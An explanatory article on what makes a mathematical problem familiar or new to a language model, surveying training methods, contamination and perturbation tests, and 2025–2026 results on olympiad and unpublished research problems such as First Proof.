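# Familiar and new mathematical problems for language models: how to tell them apart and why it matters

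## What makes a mathematical problem familiar or new to a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Much of that writing is mathematical, including textbooks, lecture notes, research papers, and competition problems with solutions. Models do better on problems that resemble this material than on problems that do not. Researchers call the first kind *in-distribution* and the second kind *out-of-distribution*; "familiar" and "new" are plain words for the same contrast. But these terms are hard to apply to a particular problem.

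Whether a problem is familiar or new to a model matters to anyone deciding what to give it. Suppose a mathematician has split a research problem into subtasks that she can state and pass on separately. If a subtask is familiar, a good model will probably return a correct argument within minutes, and she can check it against arguments she already knows. If the subtask is new, the model will return an argument that reads just as smoothly, but any gap in it may take her a day to find. Her guess about whether a subtask is familiar determines how much computing she pays for, how closely she reads the result and whether she does the work herself. A model may still be able to solve a new problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which covers 38 families of results from a single release of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026, includes a grade for work with no known precedent.

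### How a model learns mathematics

Developers train a model in stages, beginning with *pretraining*. They split a very large collection of text into tokens (words, parts of words, digits, symbols), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No one marks which passages are important, and a kind of argument that appears ten thousand times will generally affect the parameters more than one that appears twice. The term *training distribution* therefore covers both the range of text and problems a model learned from and how often each kind occurred.

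After pretraining, developers usually train the model on worked solutions. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the dominant method as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate step-by-step solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The steps a model writes before its answer are its *chain of thought*. They help because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own. To answer 17 × 24 directly, the model has to compute the whole product at once. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add those two numbers.

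In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems and a program rewards the correct results. Mathematics suits this method well because a program can compare a final number with the known answer, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares attempts at the same problem, as the prominent algorithm. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. The training step then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

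If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from it. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's attempts by its internal states and found five reasoning strategies that they could trigger with a written instruction. The same strategies appeared in three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly downloadable models from Alibaba. On any one problem, most attempts followed a single strategy. Where every attempt failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than making the same number of extra attempts in the usual way. A model can therefore fail to try a method it is capable of using, so a method's presence in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it on a given problem.

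### The textbook definition and why it fits badly

The standard definition comes from statistics. Let X be a problem and Y its answer. Training examples come from a probability distribution P_tr(X, Y), and test examples from P_te(X, Y). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls a test in-distribution when the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution when they differ, a difference known as distribution shift. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines a test as in-distribution when the process that generates the training examples is indistinguishable from the one that generates the test examples. For example, a company stays in-distribution if it trains a system on some of its customers and then uses it on more customers of the same type. The survey adds that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance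 to its training data, or cope with every kind of shift at once. Researchers therefore have to specify the kind and degree of shift they are studying, which they often forget to do.

Researchers can meet that condition when they control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studies a model that learns, letter by letter, only from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The test inputs are the same sort of stories, with one typing error in each of a chosen percentage of the words. Since the original stories contain practically no typing errors, the misspelt ones are out-of-distribution by construction, and the percentage sets the size of the shift. The paper uses a toy model because such a boundary is hard to draw for a model with massive pretraining.

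For a mathematical problem and a commercial model, the definition runs into trouble on several counts.

A single problem could come from many distributions. The question "What is 17 × 24?" is a two-digit multiplication, an arithmetic question in English and a product that equals 408. A test set of a thousand questions from any one of these groups has a distribution that can be compared with the training data, but a single question does not determine which group to use. Checking whether the exact question occurred in training does not help either, because most exercises with random numbers have never appeared in print, while the statement of a famous conjecture appears in thousands of places without a proof.

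The training data of language models are mostly undisclosed, so outsiders cannot rule out contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, lists three obstacles to applying such methods to large language models: the training data are proprietary, they are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and models are trained in several phases, so it is ambiguous which phase's data should count as the distribution. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise describes the boundary of the training distribution as blurry for models that learn from web-scale text.

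Making sure that a kind of problem is new to a model takes far more work than ordinary users can do. For *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) wanted a model with no exposure to arithmetic. They took OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, converted most numbers into words, left dates and times in their common formats and removed every document that still contained digits or symbols such as + and =. This left 45.1% of the documents. They then trained one GPT-2-sized model on the filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and confirmed that the first was much worse at predicting arithmetic. Outsiders can't do the same for a model that a company has already trained on a large part of the web.

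Synthetic training data can make a type of problem familiar to a model even if it is rare in published mathematics. As Zeng and colleagues note, the best open theorem provers, such as Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, owe much to large amounts of training data generated by other models, and models now produce and grade part of their own training material. A developer who finds a gap can have a program write a hundred thousand problems to fill it. Such problems may then be common in the next version's training set, and searching published sources would not reveal this.

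Finally, what the user puts in the prompt also matters. Including a relevant paper doesn't change the training distribution, but the model no longer has to supply the method itself. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, measured a similar effect in a small puzzle-solving network, which has about 1.1 million parameters and is not a language model. They trained versions of it on 500 different sets of rules for Sudoku-like six-by-six grids. Some versions received no information about the rules in force, some a short symbolic description, and some two solved grids from which to infer the rules. Without information, the network completed 61% of new puzzles under rule sets it had trained on. On new combinations of trained rules, it completed 99% with the description and 95% with the solved grids.

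In the same experiment, Gangloff and Hůla also tested rules whose components had never occurred together in training. The solved grids still helped on these rules, but the description lowered accuracy below that of the network with no information. The effect of extra material in a prompt depends on what the model has learned to do with material of that kind. The network is far too small to settle what happens when a mathematician pastes a long preprint into a prompt, but the result suggests that a worked example may be a safer aid than a definition.

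### What researchers call out-of-distribution

Because the definition of "out-of-distribution" is so hard to apply, researchers use the term for whatever test set they have. Wang and Zhang trained models on GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of school word problems. Their out-of-distribution tests were ASDiv, MAWPS, TabMWP and GSM-Hard, which are also collections of school word problems, though TabMWP adds tables and GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into GSM8K's questions. They report that their method beat the standard one by 3.86% on these tests and by 2.10% on the sets they trained on. This is decent evidence that the gains transfer from one source of school problems to another, but the tests don't show whether they extend to problems a mathematician would call new.

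Ai and colleagues trained on mathematics and called tests in other subjects out-of-distribution. These were GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. They wanted to check whether training on mathematics had damaged other abilities. Cui and colleagues similarly trained a model on about 17,000 mathematical problems and counted GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the question set StrategyQA as out-of-distribution. They counted every mathematics test as in-distribution, up to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. In both papers "the distribution" means the problems of the last training phase, though the models' pretraining text almost certainly included plenty of physics and a great deal of code.

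*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the subject fixed and changes what a solver has to do. It is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, in which a program generates questions from 40 templates covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. The training and test questions often look alike, but the test questions are larger, need two skills at once, or can't be solved with the method that works on the training questions. By this standard, a problem doesn't have to come from another subject, such as physics, to be new. A polynomial equation can be out-of-distribution for a model that has just solved a thousand polynomial equations. The phrase "strong out-of-distribution performance" therefore means little unless the reader knows what changed between training and test.

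### Four levels at which a problem can be new

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recommends asking how creative an idea is and in which way, rather than whether it is creative. The same approach works for familiarity, because a mathematical problem can resemble the training data in one respect and differ from it in another. Four respects cover most cases: the statement, the size or complexity, the combination of methods, and the concept itself. A problem is familiar in one of these respects if the training data contained a good deal that resembles it in that respect.

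A problem may be new only in its statement. One of OMEGA's training questions asks for the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961. That pair may never have appeared in print, but Euclid's method solves the problem in three divisions. Dividing 21385 by 2961 leaves 658, dividing 2961 by 658 leaves 329, and 329 divides 658 exactly, so the answer is 329. New numbers and wording are the mildest kind of novelty, and any test that uses unseen questions has at least this much.

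A problem is new in size or complexity when a familiar method still solves it but takes more work. OMEGA gives each problem template a measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters in a counting problem, then trains models on problems below a cut-off and tests them on problems above it. For example, it trains on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon and tests on the same count in a regular dodecagon. A solver who has learned the method should only need to do more work, while one who has learned a pattern that happens to hold for small cases will go wrong.

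A problem can be new because it combines familiar methods in an unfamiliar way. In one example from OMEGA, a model practises finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, then must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), and the remaining factors have nothing in common, so the answer is x² + 1. Sun and colleagues require that each skill appear separately in the training questions and that the test question need the skills together, so that applying one after the other is not enough. Not all of their examples meet this requirement. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves so that its centre at time t is the point (t, t²), and the question is when it first touches the x-axis. That happens when t² = 4, so the problem reduces to a single equation.

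Gangloff and Hůla show that there are degrees of familiarity within this level. If their rules are A, B, C and D, a network trained on the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D} has never applied A, B and D together, but it has practiced every pair among them. A network trained only on A with B and on C with D has had no training example in which A and C interact. Mathematicians can likewise ask how often the techniques in a subtask have been combined. Two techniques that appear together in hundreds of papers are a much more familiar combination than two techniques from fields that rarely cite each other.

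A problem is most deeply new to a model when it requires a concept the model has not learned. Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on sums and differences of the digits 1 to 9, holding back every problem in which zero was one of the terms or the whole answer. The models learned the symbol 0 from results such as 5 + 5 = 10, but they did not learn zero as a quantity and failed to generalise to problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. They had no such trouble when other digits were held out in the same way, so the difficulty was specific to zero. A few tens or hundreds of examples with zero were enough for a large improvement, and models pretrained on ordinary language needed about half as many. The experiment is little evidence of what today's far larger models could invent, since their training data contain many zeros. But it does give a controlled example of a new concept, meaning one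 that a model could not get by rearranging its training examples.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Sun and colleagues based their three tests on Boden's typology, which the tests match closely but not exactly. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. As long as chemists took every organic molecule to be a string of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé dropped that rule and opened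 up aromatic chemistry.

OMEGA turns these into three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to larger or more complex cases, compositional generalisation means combining methods the model learned separately, and transformative generalisation means replacing the familiar method with a different kind of method.

| A problem is new in its | Test in OMEGA | Test by Gangloff and Hůla | Nearest of Boden's kinds |
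|---|---|---|---|
| statement | fresh questions of the trained type | new puzzle under trained rules | none |
| size or complexity | exploratory | no counterpart | exploratory |
| combination of methods | compositional | new set of known rules, or a new pairing | combinational |
| concept | transformative, in a weak sense | new rule of a known type, in a weaker sense | transformational |

The bottom row combines two kinds of novelty. Kekulé's ring was new to chemistry, whereas OMEGA's transformative questions call for methods that mathematicians have long known but that the training questions did not require. Boden calls an idea *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, and also *historically* creative if nobody has had it before. A schoolgirl who works out a theorem of Euclid's on her own is creative in the psychological sense. OMEGA's transformative questions test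 at most for psychological creativity, while a research problem may require historical creativity.

Boden also concedes that no sharp line separates exploring a space from transforming it. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial. Her ranking of the three kinds by difficulty for computers was the opposite of OMEGA's. In 2009 she thought the combinational kind was the hardest for a machine, because machines lacked the rich store of knowledge needed to make worthwhile combinations. Pretraining on a large part of the web has since supplied much of that store, and Sun and colleagues expected transformative questions to be the hardest. Which kind is hardest therefore depends on the machine and can change within a few years.

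Recent attempts to grade AI mathematics make the same distinctions by comparing results with the published literature. *What the Machine Invented* distinguishes "new", an object or proof structure with no precedent found even though its parts are classical, from "new combination", in which the ingredients are established and only their joint use appears new. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) grades counterexamples that models found to published conjectures as off-the-shelf, standard construction, nontrivial modification or genuinely novel. An AI system searched for precedents in the first paper, and a fresh copy of the model that had produced the counterexample reviewed it in the second, so neither paper's verdicts are as authoritative as a specialist's.

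*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) proposes a way to tell new concepts from new counterexamples without a reviewer. A new concept tends to be short and to make it possible to prove results that nobody could prove before, while a new counterexample tends to be long and specific to the problem that produced it. This criterion works only in retrospect, after other people have had a chance to use the concept, so it can't help someone decide in advance whether a subtask needs a new concept.

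### One pair of polynomials

A pair of equations from OMEGA shows how much the verdict "new" depends on the solver. The training question is to solve

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0.

The familiar method is the rational root theorem. If a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a fraction p/q in lowest terms as a root, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. Dividing the equation by −4 gives 9x³ − 68x² + 103x + 60 = 0, so p divides 60 and q divides 9, which leaves 48 candidates. Trying x = 5 gives 1125 − 1700 + 515 + 60 = 0, so 5 is a root. Factoring out x − 5 leaves 9x² − 23x − 12, whose roots are 3 and −4/9. The procedure is dull, but it always finds every rational root.

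The test question comes from the same family and looks no worse:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

The only candidates for a rational root here are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. The left side is always increasing, and it equals −4 at x = 0 and 27 at x = 1, so there is exactly one real root, and it lies between 0 and 1. This root is irrational, and the polynomial has no factors of lower degree with rational coefficients, so the familiar method can't go any further.

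What works is the substitution x = t + a/t, for a suitable number a. Multiplying out the powers of t + a/t shows that

x⁵ − 5ax³ + 5a²x = t⁵ + a⁵/t⁵.

To match the equation, −5a must equal 10 and 5a² must equal 20. The choice a = −2 satisfies both. So with x = t − 2/t the equation becomes

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4.

Writing u for t⁵ and multiplying through by u gives u² − 4u − 32 = 0, or (u − 8)(u + 4) = 0, so u is 8 or −4. (OMEGA's hint speaks of a quadratic in t², but the algebra gives one in t⁵.) Taking u = 8 gives t = 2^(3/5) and 2/t = 2^(2/5), and therefore

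x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5) ≈ 0.196.

The other value, u = −4, leads to the same x.

Equations of the form x⁵ − 5ax³ + 5a²x = c are called de Moivre's quintics, and the substitution solves all of them. A similar substitution solves the general cubic. A solver only has to notice that 10 and 20 fit the pattern with a = 2; if the coefficient of x were 21, the substitution would fail. The method is therefore new to a solver who has only ever tested rational roots, but a solver who knows this family of equations will find only the problem's statement new.

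OMEGA classes the question as transformative because looking for rational roots works on the thousand problems in its reinforcement learning set. The classification is based only on that set. De Moivre's quintics may have appeared in the pretraining text, but for most models nobody outside the developer can tell whether they did or how often.

### New is not the same as hard

It is tempting to read "new" as "hard", and the two do tend to go together in research. They come apart easily, however.

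Long multiplication is familiar to language models but can still be hard for them. Dziri's plain-language account of *OMEGA* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that reliably multiplies two six-digit numbers but fails on two seven-digit ones, although the procedure is the same. This is plausible because longer calculations have more steps that can go wrong. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by the school method takes 36 single-digit products, and two seven-digit numbers take 49. If each product is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, then all 36 are right about 70% of the time and all 49 about 61%, even before the additions. Two twenty-digit numbers need 400 products, and the chance that every one is right falls below 2%. Only the size of the problem is new, and a calculator would remove the difficulty without any new mathematical idea.

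An example of the opposite case is the rank of a matrix, the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. OMEGA's training questions give a small matrix of arbitrary-looking numbers, and the familiar method is Gaussian elimination, which clears entries row by row. One of its transformative questions asks for the rank of an n-by-n matrix with a 1 wherever the row number plus the column number is even and a 0 everywhere else. Every row is either 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on or 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and neither of these is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 for every n from 2 upwards. Noticing this pattern avoids elimination, which would be tedious for large n. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, answered 70% of OMEGA's transformative rank questions correctly before Sun and colleagues gave it any training on rank.

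## How much does accuracy fall on problems the model has not seen?

A model that has really learned a method should be just as accurate when only the problem's statement is new. In tests from 2024 and early 2025, accuracy often fell considerably on such problems. By October 2026, the two best systems in a controlled test answered seven and nine out of ten research questions whose answers nobody had published. An unseen statement alone therefore no longer prevents the strongest systems from solving a problem, though this does not hold for smaller models.

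To measure the loss in accuracy, researchers look for test questions that a model has memorised, alter questions that it knows, count how often a term or procedure appears in its training data, or use questions written after its training ended. Results, especially older ones, tend to mix the effects of memorisation and difficulty, which take some care to separate.

### Questions the model has already read

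If we know what share of a test a model has memorised, we can easily calculate how much contamination raises its score. Suppose a model can solve half the unseen problems of some type and has memorised the answers to 40% of a test. It will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, or 70%. Its developer can publish that score in good faith, but users with unseen problems of the same type will see 50% accuracy.

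Outsiders rarely know what share of the problems a model has memorised, but they can look for signs of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, gave models only the opening of a test question and checked whether they could supply the rest. Their main test was MATH-500, which contains 500 competition-style problems that are easy to find online with their solutions. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

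One problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, including the 2²⁴, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama continued the same words with a different question. Mathematical skill can't recover 2²⁴ from that opening, so Qwen's result is hard to explain except by memorization.

The ability disappeared on newer problems. AIME gives the clearest comparison because it is the same competition every year. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 questions from 2024 exactly and none of the 30 from 2025, which came out after the model. It also completed none from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, another recent collection. When Wu and colleagues supplied 80% of the text, the model completed five of the 2025 AIME questions and Llama completed three.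 Those figures show how many endings a model can guess, since many AIME questions close with a stock instruction such as "find m + n".

The test measures memorised text and doesn't show exactly how much a score is inflated. A model may have memorised a question that it could also have solved, or it may have absorbed a solution without being able to recite the question. Still, harder questions would not explain the whole difference between Qwen's MATH-500 score and its score on a new collection.

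Contamination also misled researchers about training methods. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same gain for Qwen but none for Llama. They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. No model could have been trained on these expressions. On them, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

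Their explanation is that, in each update, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards will then tend to strengthen outputs the model already gives a high probability, which on MATH-500 often means a memorised answer. Part of the apparent gain also came from the format, because the standard chat layout had lowered the untrained model's score and training mostly brought it back up.

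Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, treat contamination as a spectrum that runs from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques. The truncation test detects only cases close to reproduction, so it would miss a model trained on a closely related proof with a different title and notation.

### Changing a problem the model knows

If a model has memorised particular questions, small changes to them should lower its accuracy. The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, released by Mirzadeh and colleagues in October 2024, which turns 100 of the GSM8K school word problems into templates. A program fills the templates with new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model, with smaller drops for stronger models.

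Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. For example, a problem about the number of pencils in three boxes might mention that some are a little shorter than the rest. Models often subtracted the short pencils. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 65.7 for the worst.

In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used *GSM-Symbolic* and GSM-Plus, which alters all 1,319 GSM8K test questions in several ways. It adds digits to a number (16 becomes 1600), changes its type (2 becomes 2.5), swaps it for another of the same length (16 becomes 20), rephrases the question or adds a useless condition. The useless conditions again reduced accuracy the most.

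Changing names and numbers can also lower accuracy on harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM*, by Gulati and colleagues, collects 522 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates and uses a program to vary the names and constants in 100 of them. The altered problems require the same method as the originals. The strongest model tested, again o1-preview, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variations.

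All these edits leave the original method intact. A more revealing edit looks just as small but makes the original method fail. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x. A standard inequality says that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the answer is 2√4 = 4, which x = 2 attains. If the 4 is changed to a 9, the same method gives 6. If the 4 stays but x must be at least 3, the inequality still holds, but the expression cannot equal 4 because x = 2 is no longer allowed. The expression increases for x > 2, so its minimum is now at x = 3, where it equals 13/3.

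The third version is clearly stated and needs no harder arithmetic than the other two. A solver who understood why the method works will notice the problem, but one who matched the question to a remembered type will answer 4. Since 4 is the answer to the old problem, a model that gives it has carried over the old solution. A model that fails after a change of numbers may only have made a calculation error.

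Huang and colleagues built *MATH-Perturb* on this idea in February 2025. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, and edited each one twice, once so that the original method still worked and once so that it did not. On the edits that broke the method, accuracy fell by about 16 points for o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They found cases in which a model applied the original technique without checking that its conditions still held. This is worrying for someone about to give a model a lemma, because many research questions differ from the textbook version by a small extra hypothesis.

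### Harder arithmetic, unclear wording

A drop in accuracy on altered problems does not prove memorisation, because the altered versions may be harder or less clear than the originals. A good student might also do worse on them.

The arithmetic half of this objection is persuasive. Qwen's accuracy on the new expressions that Wu and colleagues generated fell as the number of steps grew, although the model could not have memorised any of those expressions. Replacing 16 with 1600 in a school problem might lower accuracy for the same reason. The fair comparison is therefore the GSM-Plus test that replaces a number with another of the same length. Averaging this test with those that add digits or decimals, as the main comparison in *AbstRaL* does, overstates the effect of new numbers alone.

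The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose partly tests whether arithmetic errors cause these drops in accuracy. They trained models to replace the numbers in a question with symbols, reason with the symbols and leave the final calculation to an equation solver. The drop from changed numbers almost vanished, as one would expect if arithmetic had caused much of it. But the training also taught the models to look past the surface of a question, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The drop from irrelevant conditions shrank but did not disappear, and an equation solver can't correct a model that sets up the wrong calculation.

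Adding a useless condition can make a problem's wording ambiguous. Every sentence in a school exercise usually matters, so a careful pupil might wonder whether broken pencils count as pencils. Some of the accuracy loss in *GSM-Symbolic* probably reflects reasonable guesses about what the question meant. An edit such as "x is at least 3" avoids this ambiguity, but a problem on which the standard method fails is usually harder for everybody. Overall accuracy on such edits therefore reflects both difficulty and memorisation, and the wrong answers are better evidence of memorisation than the score.

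The truncation test avoids both complaints, because reciting the missing half of a question requires neither arithmetic nor interpretation. So memorisation of public test sets is well established for the models of that period. It is less certain how much of any given drop in accuracy memorisation explains, and it may not explain much of the drop that occurs when the numbers in school problems are changed.

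These drops describe only the models tested. The strongest models in the 2024 tests lost almost no accuracy when only names and numbers changed. Newer systems have since produced complete proofs of new olympiad and research problems, so it would be surprising if changing a constant still lowered their accuracy by 20 points. The fresh problems described below are more informative tests of the newest systems. Edits that break a method are probably still worth trying on any model, because they test whether it checks a theorem's conditions, and even fluent proofs from October 2026 could fail to do so.

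### How often the training data contain something

A model can also do badly on an unaltered problem because its training data contained few similar ones. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi and colleagues studied GPT-J, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, then tested the model on arithmetic problems with common and rare numbers. On some tasks, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the terms than for the rarest tenth. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which may explain part of the gap. But multiplication is the same procedure for all numbers, so a gap this large suggests that GPT-J had learned many separate facts and little of the method.

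Larger models seem to depend less on particular facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how far individual training documents had pushed two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, towards a given answer. The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions but mostly did not for mathematical ones. The documents that most influenced mathematical answers tended to show the procedure, as a formula or code, and a document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with others.

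The relevant count is therefore how often the model has seen the method, rather than the statement. A lemma that nobody has written down may still be easy for a model that has read many proofs of the same kind. A model may also need only a few examples, as it did when Zeng and colleagues taught their models about zero. Nobody has shown how that result carries over to research techniques, but it suggests that a model may be able to learn a technique from a few dozen good expositions.

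### Problems with no published answer

The most direct way to exclude memorised answers is to test a model on problems whose solutions had not been released when its training ended. New competitions provide such problems every year, and *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović and colleagues, tests models on each one soon after it takes place. It found strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024, in agreement with the truncation test, and the best public models scored just under 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

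The results were different a year later. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, trained from Nvidia's Nemotron models, that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. The official graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. Its accuracy on these unseen problems was uneven. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, and its automatic graders had accepted both failed proofs. An unreleased OpenAI model had already scored 35 out of 42 in 2025.

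Research questions are a harder test than olympiad problems, which have new statements but follow a style with decades of published solutions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) presents 100 research-level questions with known answers that 49 mathematicians compiled between April 1 and May 15, 2026. After one attempt by each of five leading models, 41 questions remained unsolved. After twenty attempts by each of three models, 16 remained. After three attempts by each of two models that spend much longer on a problem, only 2 remained. Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded is generous, but it shows that most of the questions left after the first round were within the models' reach.

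First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has the most careful design. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They had proved each answer in about five pages or less and shown the proofs to nobody outside the project, and they kept the posted proofs encrypted until the test was over. Beforehand, they tried about twenty questions on Google and OpenAI models, with data sharing switched off, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer. The questions were not perfectly isolated, because Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

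The first batch has no official score, because the organisers let anyone take part and did not grade the entries. OpenAI believed at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct and withdrew another. An internal model produced the proofs, and the company's staff chose the best of several attempts on some problems. In February Scientific American reported that no model had come close to solving all ten.

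The organisers ran the second batch themselves, from May 28 to June 1. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes its ten new problems, which had human proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous solutions as they would a journal submission, and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system's solution passed on seven of the ten problems. A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to twelve pages. Its scale ran from −1 to 1 and penalised wrong answers more than missing ones, and the organisers counted 0.5 or more as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists all five systems' scores.

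| Batch | System | Main underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6, with one problem lost to a technical fault |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | the same | 5 |
| June 2026 | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1, in a run damaged by timeouts |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
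| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | the same | 7 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The table counts the editors' decisions. First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil, a program that has several models check and correct one another, gained two correct answers between the batches, which would make its June total seven. The editors' June decisions give it six, plus one problem on which OpenAI's interface failed and ProofCouncil produced no solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the total as "six or seven" and notes that some answers were borderline.

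In October, at least one system answered each of the ten questions correctly. The gain since June looks real, but its size is uncertain. A system that solves seven of ten problems could have a true success rate on such questions anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The problems, the length limits and the scoring also changed. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate and points out that "correct" includes solutions with small, fixable errors.

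These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on an average research lemma, because the organisers had removed the easy ones. Before the second batch, they gave every candidate problem to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and none of these models solved any of the final ten. The organisers discarded one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. A mathematician's everyday subtasks are not filtered this way and should be easier on average. Open problems are harder. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of Paul Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them, about two, on a budget of $300 a problem.

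The ten June problems are also the best available evidence on what makes an unpublished problem easy or hard. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best where a problem resembled results already in the literature. Richard Schwartz's problem was a disguised form of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He had worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and settled it in a 2025 paper, then restated it for a different class of maps so that his theorem would not apply directly. Although the exact question was new, three of the four systems recognised the connection and translated his proof. Some solutions even kept his labels for the points, and two did not cite his paper. Schwartz guessed that a solver without his paper might have needed years.

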